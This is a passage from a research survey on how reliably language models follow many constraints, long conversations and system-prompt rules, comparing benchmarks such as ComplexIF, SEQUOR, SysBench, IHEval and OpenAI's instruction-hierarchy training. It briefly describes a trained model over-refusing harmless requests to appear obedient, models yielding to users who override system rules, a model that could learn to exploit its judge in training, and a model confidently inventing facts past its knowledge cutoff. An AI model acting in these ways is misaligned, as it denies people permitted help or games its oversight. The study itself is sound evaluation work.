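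Jaroslawicz and colleagues also compared error rates in the first and last thirds of the list. The rates were about equal for short lists. The last third did worst relative to the first in lists of 150 to 200 words, and the difference shrank again beyond 300, apparently because models were missing words throughout the list. In CSE, which shuffled the constraints and used at most twelve, position made almost no difference, as these results would suggest.

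Most models maintained the quality of the report, except o3 and o4-mini, which wrote very little. When it had to include 500 keywords, o3 produced about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword.

Newer models do much better on this test. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (May 2026) repeated it, and three of the original models gave similar results to before, within about ten points at 500 words. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words on lists of up to 5,000, with one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750. Very long lists also led to different kinds of failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its output on reasoning and wrote little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes replied that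 the request was impractical. Arize sells software for monitoring such systems, the post is not a formal paper, and GPT-5.5's results rest on 92 calls, but the improvement over 2025 is too large for noise to explain.

The same GPT-5.5 drops below 50% at seven constraints in CSE. Two differences explain the contrast with the keyword studies: how the pass rate is measured and what kind of constraint is tested. Both keyword studies give the constraint-level rate. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses 50, so it fails by the task-level rate. Even with 150 words, a rate of 99% would produce a complete report only 22% of the time if misses were independent. As for the kind of constraint, a required word needs only one suitable sentence, whereas an exact word count or a ban on repetition depends on every sentence, including those the model adds to satisfy other constraints.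 In CSE, too, required words were among the constraints that degraded least.

When the rules are more varied, models still can't follow hundreds of them without error, at least in the studies available. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Eliav with 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, nearly every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule, regardless of where the rules appeared in the prompt or how they were formatted. For half the answers to follow all 80 rules, a model would have to follow each rule 99.1% of the time.

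Kutomanov addresses the problem of unlike instructions by making them all alike. In his test, the model copies a meaningless text and replaces certain words with others according to a list of rules. Each replacement is either right or wrong, and no rule depends on another. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Only one model has been tested this way so far, and a list of word swaps is even less like a system prompt than CSE's puzzles are.

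## What wording, order, conversation length and reasoning change

Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE) and the keyword studies put every constraint into one message. People who use a chat assistant often add requirements only after reading an answer. They also word the same requirement in different ways, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Any of these could affect how many constraints a response meets. The broadest evidence comes from ComplexIF, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from conversations.

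### How ComplexIF builds its tasks

Xu and colleagues took requests from existing benchmarks and had a language model remove any requirements about the form of the answer, leaving only the task. A model then planned a conversation with four to ten user messages about each task and worked in one to three constraints from IFBench. The first constraint always went into the opening message and any others into later ones, and each applied until the end of the conversation. A program discarded the task if the rewriting had changed a number or a quoted phrase.

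Next, a strong model (GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6) played the assistant, while the simulated user adjusted each planned message to what the assistant had written. The strong model had up to eight tries at the final reply, and the task stayed in the benchmark only if at least one try satisfied every constraint. This filter removes contradictory tasks without human work, but it doesn't guarantee that a strong model can solve the remaining tasks reliably. A task that the model solves in one try out of ten has a 57% chance of passing the filter ($1-0.9^8$).

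The result is 1,245 tasks that programs can check. A tested model receives the whole conversation, including the earlier replies, and writes only the last reply. In one task, the user wants a poem and asks in the third message that each sentence begin with the last word of the sentence before. In the fourth message, the user asks for a revision without repeating the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 failed the task because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

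A second set of 1,471 tasks, the rubric split, covers requirements that need a judge, such as a tone or a persona. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these tasks by moving AdvancedIF prompts to new topics, and wrote a rubric for each, with 6.8 items on average. It also had to produce at least one fully compliant response in eight tries. Of these tasks, 529 include a system prompt. One such prompt describes a social media assistant whose knowledge of trends ends in early 2023 and who must admit this when a user asks about anything later. When asked for the best hashtags of June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro confidently listed some.

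### Fourteen models on ComplexIF

The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each model satisfied every constraint.

| Model | One constraint | Two | Three | All program-checked tasks | Rubric split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3 | 32.4 | 22.8 | 36.2 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 27.6 | 15.3 | 31.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 28.8 | 64.0 |
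| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6 | 20.8 | 12.1 | 27.5 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5 | 19.5 | 10.2 | 26.2 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 32.5 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 23.5 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 22.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 27.2 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 20.1 | 61.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.5 | 14.4 | 7.0 | 18.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.0 | 11.6 | 8.4 | 15.8 | 56.8 |
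| Qwen3.5 4B | 19.7 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 55.4 |
| Average | 33.4 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 25.1 | 64.5 |

The table slightly favors the proprietary models because the Claude and Gemini models reasoned before answering, while the open models ran with reasoning off. The exception was GPT-OSS 120B, which can't turn reasoning off and ran at medium effort. The table omits OpenAI's proprietary models and the newest models from Anthropic and Google.

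Most of these models fail even a single IFBench constraint most of the time, because the constraints are hard. The hardest requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. The Claude and open models failed it in all 369 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31. On the rubric split, where the requirements are closer to ordinary requests, models satisfied 90.6% of individual items, but their task-level rate still fell from 75.7% on tasks with one to three items to 28.3% on the 24 tasks with 15 or more.

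The constraint-level rate for program-checked tasks follows a different pattern from the one in CSE. It was 33.4% with one constraint, 40.1% with two and about 38% with three. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra constraints don't make each one harder to satisfy and that the whole decline comes from having to satisfy them jointly. The eight-try filter may instead explain the pattern. A task with one hard constraint is more likely to pass the filter than a task that combines it with two others, so the remaining tasks with several constraints probably contain easier constraints, or easier versions of them. That would also explain the otherwise strange rise between one constraint and two. The flat rate is therefore weak evidence against Vasileva's finding that models meet each constraint less often when others are present.

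Failures cluster in both benchmarks. Every model passed more tasks than it would have if its failures on different constraints were independent, by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 points with three. Of the 1,168 tasks that Xu and colleagues used for this kind of analysis, 36% were failed by all 14 models and 4% were passed by all 14.

*LIFT* (2026) varies the number of constraints per section of a document. When that number stayed fixed, constraints elsewhere in the document affected frontier models only mildly, while smaller models continued to get worse. For the strongest models, difficulty seems to depend mainly on how many constraints apply to the same passage.

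### Three judges, one set of responses

Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B judge the same responses on the rubric split. The scores in the table are averages over the three judges. A model's score varied by 5.0 to 8.7 points depending on the judge. Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% of responses, GPT-OSS 120B 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%. These differences are larger than most gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking, but the ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation between any two judges was at least 0.97). Comparing models under one judge is therefore fairly safe, but a rubric score is hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it.

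Single verdicts are less reliable than the rankings suggest. On the items that needed a judge, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed 94.5% of the time. Since about nine in ten items pass under any judge, two judges with unrelated verdicts would still agree about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.64 for this pair and 0.57 and 0.53 for the other two pairs. Such errors average out over the thousands of verdicts in a benchmark, but the reward for one response in training depends on only a few verdicts.

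A judge might also favour its own responses. GPT-OSS 120B gave itself 2.8 points more than the other two judges did on average, but its scores for unrelated weak models were higher by similar amounts, so Xu and colleagues see no clear sign of favouritism. They do not report the same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 8 points above the average of the other judges, compared with 2 to 6.5 points for other companies' models. Opus 4.6 also wrote the tasks and the rubrics. Both factors may have helped it rank first on the rubric split, although it also ranks first under the other two judges.

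### The order of constraints

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the order of constraints matters, using system prompts for business texts such as marketing emails and internal memos. Each prompt lists 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21, which includes a set tone, short paragraphs, required keywords and a reply in JSON, a data format. The 4,000 prompts spread each constraint fairly evenly over the positions in the list, so that a few hard constraints can't lower the results for one position.

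Purpura and colleagues ran seven models in November 2025. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models met constraints near the top of the list more often, a primacy effect. Mixtral, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash met later constraints more often, a recency effect. For Claude and Gemini, compliance peaked at position 19 and dropped abruptly at position 20. The researchers suspect that the models' architectures explain the difference between the two groups, but they can't check this for the closed models.

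They score position $p$ by the share of constraints at that position that the model met, across all lists with at least $p$ constraints. Position 2 therefore averages over short and long lists, and position 18 only over long ones. Nearly all the models did worse on lists of more than 15 constraints, so late positions would score lower even if order made no difference. This probably explains part of the primacy effect. The recency effect is harder to dismiss, because the bias lowers scores at late positions. The jump between positions 19 and 20 could easily be due to chance, since only about 200 of the prompts have a twentieth constraint.

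In ComplexIF, models satisfied a constraint from the opening message as often as one from just before the final reply. Position made almost no difference in CSE either. But ComplexIF covers at most 3 constraints and CSE at most 12, and the results come mostly from newer models. ComplexIF also varies which message contains a constraint, not the constraint's place in a list. Most likely, order matters little in short lists and somewhat in long ones, in a direction that depends on the model. General advice to put the most important rule first, or last, has little support.

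Which constraints a prompt contains seems to matter much more. In Purpura and colleagues' data, Llama 3.3 70B followed an instruction to organise the text into lists with dashes 99% of the time, compared with 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7% for a small DeepSeek-R1 model. All three avoided contradictions at least 99% of the time, although the lenient scoring counted half marks or more as compliance.

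Some pairs of constraints also conflicted. Models that had to use certain keywords were less likely to reach a target readability score, with correlations of −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral. Long keywords could explain this, since readability formulas penalise long words. CSE had almost no such pairs, which suggests that conflicts depend on which constraints are used and that business rules may conflict more often than the constraints in CSE's puzzles.

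### The length of the conversation

In ComplexIF, conversation length had no detectable effect on the share of models that solved a task, for conversations of four to ten user messages. Each additional message raised that share by an estimated 0.53 points, with a standard error of 0.46, so a fall of more than about two points between four and ten messages is unlikely. The design can't fully separate the effect of conversation length from that of a constraint's age, because the first constraint always appears in the opening message.

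In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated much longer conversations, with 50 user messages each, and scored every reply. They took constraints such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "Talk in 3rd person" from real chats. They kept only those that suit many questions, that models don't already follow without being asked, and on which three judge models usually agreed. GPT-OSS 120B then judged the replies of 11 models, most of them small or medium-sized and open. When tested on 1,000 responses from each of two models, for which the correct verdicts were known, it was right 93.6% of the time.

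A reply counts as a success only if it satisfies every constraint in force. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed between the first reply and the fiftieth.

| Constraints | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One from the start | −26.1 | −10.5 |
| Three from the start | −37.5 | −24.4 |
| One at first, then one more every ten messages, up to three | −65.4 | −40.0 |
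| One, replaced every ten messages | −22.7 | −11.5 |
| Random mixture of additions and replacements | −27.2 | −9.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, lost about as much as the abstract reports, which is 11% with one constraint and 40% with several. The average model lost far more.

The 65-point drop is partly due to conversations ending with more constraints than they started with. But models given a third constraint partway through also did worse than models given all three at the start, so introducing constraints gradually seems to lower accuracy in itself. Whenever a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its level at the start of the conversation, even after 40 messages, so a long transcript alone can't cause the failures. Either the time since the constraint appeared or the replies since then must matter.

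The simplest explanation for the difference between SEQUOR and ComplexIF is that ten messages are too few for the decline to show. The studies also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In ComplexIF a strong model wrote them, and in the poem task they all follow the rules, so the tested model has good examples to follow. In SEQUOR each model continues from its own replies. If it breaks a rule once, the faulty reply stays in the conversation, and the model may copy the mistake in its next reply. This is conjecture, since neither study swapped the earlier replies to test it.

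Some of SEQUOR's decline also comes from truncation. When a conversation exceeded a model's context limit, Canaverde and colleagues cut the oldest part, which could include the constraint itself. GPT-OSS 120B wrote so much that its conversations with one constraint averaged 95,000 tokens, and most of the models have limits between 128,000 and 256,000. But in the random mixture, the constraints in force were never more than 15 messages old, and the average model's score still fell by 27 points. SEQUOR tested no frontier models, so it is unclear how well the best current models would do over 50 messages.

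### Wording

The same requirement can also be worded differently. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expanded each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten. Each group contains the original, three rephrasings, three versions with an extra constraint that the scoring ignores, and three with a slightly different requirement or task, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400". They tested 46 models on the new benchmark, IFEval++. A model gets credit for a group only if it passes all ten prompts.

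The table shows results for GPT-5, the best model, and Llama 3.3 70B, the best open one. In each middle column, a model succeeds only if it passes the original and all three variants of one kind.

| Model | Original alone | With rephrasings | With an extra constraint | With a changed requirement or task | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |

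The very small Qwen3-0.6B fell further, from 58.0% to 22.2%. Dong and colleagues take these drops as evidence that current models are unreliable when prompts differ in small ways. Part of the drop follows from the arithmetic in the previous section, because a group of ten prompts gives a model ten chances to fail. If GPT-5 passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time, it would pass all ten in 66% of groups. It actually did so in 78.4% of groups, which is between that 66% and the 95.9% it would reach if the variants made no difference.

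Across three rephrasings, rewording alone lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 3.2. Wording therefore has a real but small effect on good models. Adding a constraint lowered the scores more, by 9.4 and 12.1 points respectively, even though the programs never checked whether the models followed it. This again looks like an effect of the number of constraints, with the models meeting the original ones less reliably because they had one more to follow.

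Small changes to a number in a prompt can also make models fail. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in 48 prompts in steps of ten, and changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many responses fail. When two Qwen models rated their confidence that they would follow a given prompt, the ratings predicted success barely better than chance. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations did better but was far from reliable.

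### Reasoning

Reasoning is the only one of the four factors that a developer can use to raise the pass rate directly. Xu and colleagues ran three open models at different reasoning settings on the program-checked tasks.

| Model and setting | Tasks with every constraint satisfied | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning off | 16.0% | about 700 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning on | 28.0% | 5,300–6,100 |
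| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning off | 22.3% | about 700 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning on | 37.6% | 5,300–6,100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low effort | 12.7% | 767 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, medium effort | 16.5% | 1,217 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, high effort | 23.1% | 4,088 |

Reasoning improves the two Qwen models by 12 and 15 points, about twice what Qwen3.5 gains from growing from 4 to 27 billion parameters. It also uses roughly eight times as many tokens (the paper gives one range for both models), which makes responses slower and more expensive. With the same number of tokens, a model could write about eight responses without reasoning, and a program could pick one that passes. Xu and colleagues did not make that comparison, so the table shows that reasoning helps but not that it is the best use of the tokens. One advantage of reasoning is that it needs no program to pick the right response.

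The sampling settings also have to suit the model. When Qwen3.5 9B reasoned and always chose the most probable next token, it fell into repetitive loops and hit its 32,768-token limit on 73% of tasks. With the developer's recommended settings, this happened on 2%.

Other studies mostly agree, with some exceptions. Dong and colleagues found that more reasoning usually raised scores on IFEval++, especially for GPT-5-mini, but lowered them for Qwen3-32B. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest among the open models on that benchmark without such reasoning. In tests by Purpura and colleagues, performance dropped more steeply beyond 15 constraints for the two reasoning models, both with only 8 billion parameters, than for the others. Small models may lose track of a long list while reasoning about it, but no experiment has tested this.

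These gains seem to conflict with CSE, in which an instruction to plan before writing did not change the point at which models failed half the tasks. No study has tested reasoning and an instruction to plan on the same models and tasks, so any explanation is conjecture. The most plausible is that reasoning involves much more than planning. Xu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a model can use the extra text to plan its response around the constraints and to check them before it answers. Checking may well be what helps. A plan would not have prevented "sea" and "Sea-light", but checking the draft could have caught the mistake. The gains from self-correction in Vasileva's tests are consistent with this explanation.

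The planning test kept the output budget equal, but turning reasoning on makes a model write eight times as much text, so some of the gain from reasoning could come from the extra computation alone. The Qwen models also started with no reasoning, while the models in the planning test may already have planned without being prompted.

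## Why models fail to keep to system prompts

AdvancedIF left open how much of its low system-prompt scores was due to the system prompts themselves. Other studies isolate that effect better.

### How a system prompt reaches the model

A language model processes its input as a single sequence of tokens. Before each reply, software joins the system prompt, the earlier messages and the new request into that sequence, with short markers that show where each part begins and who wrote it. An operating system checks a user's rights before letting them change a protected file, but a language model has no such check. A rule in the system prompt outranks a user's request only if training has taught the model to treat text differently depending on the marker before it. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with computer privileges and points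 out that a learned priority is open to accidental errors as well as manipulation. It also notes that DeepSeek-R1's published format puts the system prompt at the front of the conversation without its own marker.

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured whether the marker affects attention in three open models. Attention is the set of weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes. Labelling the same text as a user message instead of a system message hardly changed the share of attention it received. The paper concludes that the training data matters more than the marker. However, the measurement averages over all layers of the network, so it could miss a few components that do respond to the marker, and it doesn't show whether the replies changed.

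A model can break a system prompt in several ways. If the library assistant explains card renewal in 95 words, it has broken the length limit even though nothing in the visitor's message conflicted with it. It may also keep to the limit at first but exceed it later in the conversation, such as in the fifth reply. If a visitor asks for a bulleted list and gets one, the model has followed the visitor's request when it should have followed a rule in the system prompt. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates instruction following, which concerns whether a response satisfies an instruction, from the instruction hierarchy, which determines which instruction prevails when two conflict.

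### Rules that nothing contradicts

SysBench contains 500 system messages, each paired with five user messages. Annotators selected the system messages from online logs and rewrote them. Of the 2,500 user messages, 1,951 are compatible with the system message and 549 conflict with it. On average, about 2.4 of the system message's constraints apply to each reply. GPT-4o judged each reply against its own hand-written checklist and agreed with human verdicts more than 94% of the time.

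The table shows results for some of the 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The first two columns give the percentage of replies that met every applicable constraint. The last two cover the 356 conversations in which later messages depend on earlier ones.

| Model | Compatible request | Conflicting request | First reply correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 71.4 | 84.8 | 33.7 |
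| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.6 | 76.5 | 81.7 | 32.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75.8 | 68.3 | 82.3 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 67.4 | 52.6 | 78.9 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.7 | 59.0 | 69.9 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9 | 47.7 | 53.9 | 5.1 |

Most models did worse when the user's request conflicted with the system message, but most failures happened without a conflict. GPT-4o failed on roughly 433 compatible requests and 157 conflicting ones, so in almost three quarters of its failures it could have followed both the system message and the request. The proportion depends on the benchmark's mix of requests, but conflicts are probably rare in most real products too.

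GPT-3.5 did better on conflicting requests than on compatible ones, which Qin, Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sharp awareness of priority. A simpler explanation is that conflicting requests are easier, because the reply only has to keep to the system message and a short refusal will often do. A compatible request needs a full answer that satisfies both the system message and the user. This difference probably makes the other models look better at handling conflicts than they are, too.

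*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether models follow a rule less reliably when it moves from the user's message to the system prompt. It has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, all scored by programs. One task takes prompts from IFEval and presents each in three ways: with the formatting rules and the request together in one user message, with the rules moved to the system prompt, and with the rules in the system prompt while the user asks for an incompatible format. The table gives scores for that task on single messages, and its last column gives the average score across all nine tasks when instructions conflict.

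| Model | Rules in user message | Rules in system prompt | Conflicting format request | Conflicts, all nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 85.6 | 49.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 82.3 | 33.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 35.8 | 47.8 |
| Mistral Large | 83.6 | 81.7 | 25.2 | 29.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.9 | 68.4 | 10.8 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 82.9 | 14.3 | 14.0 |

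Moving the rules lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's score by 12.5 points and most of the other models' scores by 2 to 5, but did not lower Qwen2 72B's. A rule's position therefore matters in itself, but for most of these models it mattered much less than the number of rules did in the studies above.

Models also follow system prompts less reliably as the number of rules grows. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if the player does this, write that". No rule conflicted with any message, yet pass rates for GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 fell towards zero as the list grew. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, held up better. This matters in practice because the real prompts that Mu and colleagues took from two public collections of custom assistants had 5.1 checkable rules on average.

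### Rules lost over several turns

In SysBench, GPT-4o followed every rule through all five replies in about a third of the dependent conversations. Repetition alone explains most of this low rate, which could be mistaken for steady forgetting. GPT-4o got 76.4% of replies right overall. If failures were independent, a model with that rate would get five in a row right 26% of the time.

Dividing each published survival rate by the one before it shows how often a model gets the next reply right when it has made no mistake so far. If this rate falls, the model is getting worse. For GPT-4o in dependent conversations, it falls from 85% at the first reply to 78% at the fifth, with most of the drop after the first reply. For Qwen2 72B it falls from 79% to 53%, so that model does get worse. But in conversations whose messages are unrelated, Qwen2 72B's rate hardly changes, at 72% for the first reply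 and 71% for the fifth. The fifth-reply rates are based on only 83 and 41 conversations, but they suggest that the length of the conversation isn't the main problem.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of a model's own mistakes by replacing its earlier replies with correct ones. In conversations whose turns depended on each other, this raised the share of later replies that followed every rule. When the turns were unrelated, the change was no larger than the random variation in the first turn, which has no earlier reply to correct. ERNIE-4, which had deteriorated badly over the conversation, gained the most. At least over five turns, these results support the explanation suggested above for the decline in SEQUOR, that a model copies the errors in its earlier replies.

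A conversation can also drift away from its rules without any mistake by the model. Mu and colleagues tested this with 504 cases in their RealGuardrails benchmark. They filled the history with examples of unrelated tasks, such as translation, and then checked whether the model still followed its system prompt. GPT-4o passed 54.6% of these cases and o3-mini passed 81.5%. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model find the relevant rule in a long context. Reasoning seemed to help less when the model had to resolve a conflict.

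### Requests that override a rule

Models did far worse on conflicts in the IHEval table than in the SysBench table. GPT-4o lost 36 points in IHEval when a user asked for a different format, compared with 6 points in SysBench. Part of the difference comes from how the benchmarks work. For IHEval, Zhang and colleagues chose conflicts that had confused models in trials. They also gave low scores to replies that asked the user for clarification or tried to satisfy both sides, reasoning that such replies treat the two instructions as equals. That standard is right for a security rule, but a customer might prefer to be asked. Even so, Llama 3.1 70B scored over 80% with the rules in the system prompt and 14% once the user's request conflicted with them, so it could follow the rules but mostly gave way to the latest request. Zhang and colleagues also found that stricter wording changed the results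 and that larger models weren't consistently better at resolving conflicts.

RealGuardrails has 239 handwritten cases closer to ordinary use. Mu and colleagues based them on 14 real system prompts and included requests that fit the system prompt and requests that conflict with it, without any technical tricks. In one case, the system prompt limits the assistant to writing sales emails, and a user who can't work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription asks for a cold email to Apple's chief executive. GPT-4o explained that it could help only with sales emails, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. About half the cases add a list of banned words to the system prompt, which made them considerably harder. GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the handwritten cases and o3-mini passed 83.3%. GPT-4o also judged the responses, and its scores matched Mu and colleagues' own labels on 94% of a hand-labelled sample.

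### Training on many different system prompts

If priority is learned, the obvious remedy is better training data. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that open models of the time adapted poorly to unfamiliar system messages. It suggests that they may have seen too few in training, often only a sentence such as "You are a helpful assistant". When the system message never changes, training gives a model no incentive to use it.

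The Multifaceted Collection is a dataset for training models to follow system messages. For each of about 66,000 user instructions, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three sets of preferences covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. It turned each set into a system message and wrote a response to match, producing 197,000 system messages with a response for each. For instance, a request for help with a Python function comes with a system message about a mentor whose pupil knows basic programming and wants to see several approaches. Because the same request appears with three different responses, a model can predict the right one only by using the system message.

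Lee and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on this data to produce Janus. They tested it on 921 prompts with new system messages. Human evaluators judged its responses at least as good as those of Mistral's own chat version 75.2% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 66.4% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the training responses, and a proprietary model also helped write the test's system messages and scoring criteria, so Janus had an advantage over models not trained on this style. Janus's prompt format puts the system message and the request together inside the markers for a user's turn, so Janus learned from the content alone which part set the standing preferences.

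The collection teaches a model to use a system message but contains few examples of conflict, since its system messages describe preferences that suit the user's request. Mu and colleagues used 20,000 of its examples and added 1,850 realistic system prompts collected from public assistants. For each of these prompts, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about five compatible and five conflicting user messages. They used GPT-4o's replies as examples for fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses.

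They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse, without a separate reward model. For the realistic prompts, the worse response came from a weaker model that often broke the rules. For the Multifaceted Collection, it was the response to the same request under another system message. The second kind of pair is particularly useful because the rejected response is good except that it follows the wrong preferences. Lee and colleagues had built such pairs too, and also used them to train a reward model.

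The table shows the percentage of cases passed. System-IFEval moves IFEval's constraints into the system prompt and has programs check them.

| Model | Handwritten | Unrelated history | System-IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as released | 47.3 | 61.9 | 66.2 |
| With fine-tuning | 50.6 | 29.2 | 64.3 |
| With DPO | 72.0 | 83.3 | 77.0 |
| With both | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| Released model, checking its own reply | 51.5 | 69.8 | 70.4 |
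| Released model, guided decoding | 57.7 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Both kinds of training, guided decoding | 68.2 | 83.9 | 85.1 |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone did little, and it halved the score when the prompt included an unrelated conversation history, perhaps because most of the examples contained only one user message. Training on contrasts between good and bad responses helped much more. DPO alone scored highest in the first column, but on two tests with hostile users it did the same as simple fine-tuning or worse, so Mu and colleagues preferred to combine the two methods. GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and also judged the first two columns, which may have inflated the gains there. This can't explain the 18-point gain on System-IFEval, where programs check the responses.

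Guided decoding changes how the model chooses words and needs no training. At each step the model computes the probability of every possible next token twice, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference. If $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ the rest of the conversation and $t$ a candidate token, the adjusted probability is proportional to

$$p(t \mid u)\left(\frac{p(t \mid s,u)}{p(t \mid u)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

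With $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary generation. Suppose the library's system prompt lowers the chance of a bullet character from 30% to 10%. With $\gamma = 2$, the chance falls to about 3% before rescaling. Mu and colleagues call this method classifier-free guidance. It also excludes tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. The method roughly doubles the computation, and it added little once the model had learned to follow system prompts through DPO.

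### OpenAI's training on conflicts

Developers have since trained models directly to follow the hierarchy. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), GPT-5's system card describes a chain of command among sources of instructions. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such training at OpenAI. It ranks system messages from OpenAI first, then developer messages, then user messages, then the output of tools such as web search. In this ranking, the library's rules would be a developer message, although this report calls them a system prompt.

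Each training task contains a simple rule in a high-ranking message, such as "Output must be valid JSON", and a program that checks it. Another model writes a lower-ranking message that conflicts with the rule. The rules are deliberately easy to follow. If they were hard, a failure could mean either that the model prioritized the wrong message or that it couldn't do the task, and the reward would not teach priorities. Guo and colleagues use programs instead of a judge model because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) also reports that judge models tend to score responses higher when they obey the user and break the system prompt.

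The table shows results for GPT-5-Mini before and after this training, as percentages.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System-IFEval | 92 | 96 |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 82 | 89 |
| RealGuardrails, unrelated history | 88 | 95 |
| Internal conflicts, system against user | 84 | 95 |
| Internal conflicts, developer against user | 83 | 95 |
| Internal conflicts, system against developer | 86 | 86 |
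| Harmless requests that look forbidden | 79 | 100 |
| Wins against o1 in ordinary chat | 71 | 66 |
| User preference score | 46 | 40 |

Even before the training, GPT-5-Mini did far better on RealGuardrails than GPT-4o had in early 2025, although the two papers may have used different judges. GPT-5-Mini is one of OpenAI's smaller models from 2025, so the newest flagships may well do better still. The gains from training on simple rules that programs can check also carried over to realistic rules that need a judge, which suggests that the model learned something general about which instructions take priority.

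The losses in ordinary chat are small, but they matter for a product that mostly receives harmless requests. Larger losses appear when the training leaves out harmless requests that merely resemble forbidden ones, since a model can look obedient to its system prompt by refusing too much. That version kept to the higher-ranking rules slightly more often (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but its score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

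### When changing the system prompt makes little difference

All this implies that the text of a system prompt strongly affects behaviour. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which it didn't. The paper studies assistants that keep facts about a user from earlier conversations and insert them into the system prompt. Such an assistant may bring up facts unrelated to the request, or it may defer to the user's stored beliefs when the question calls for an objective answer.

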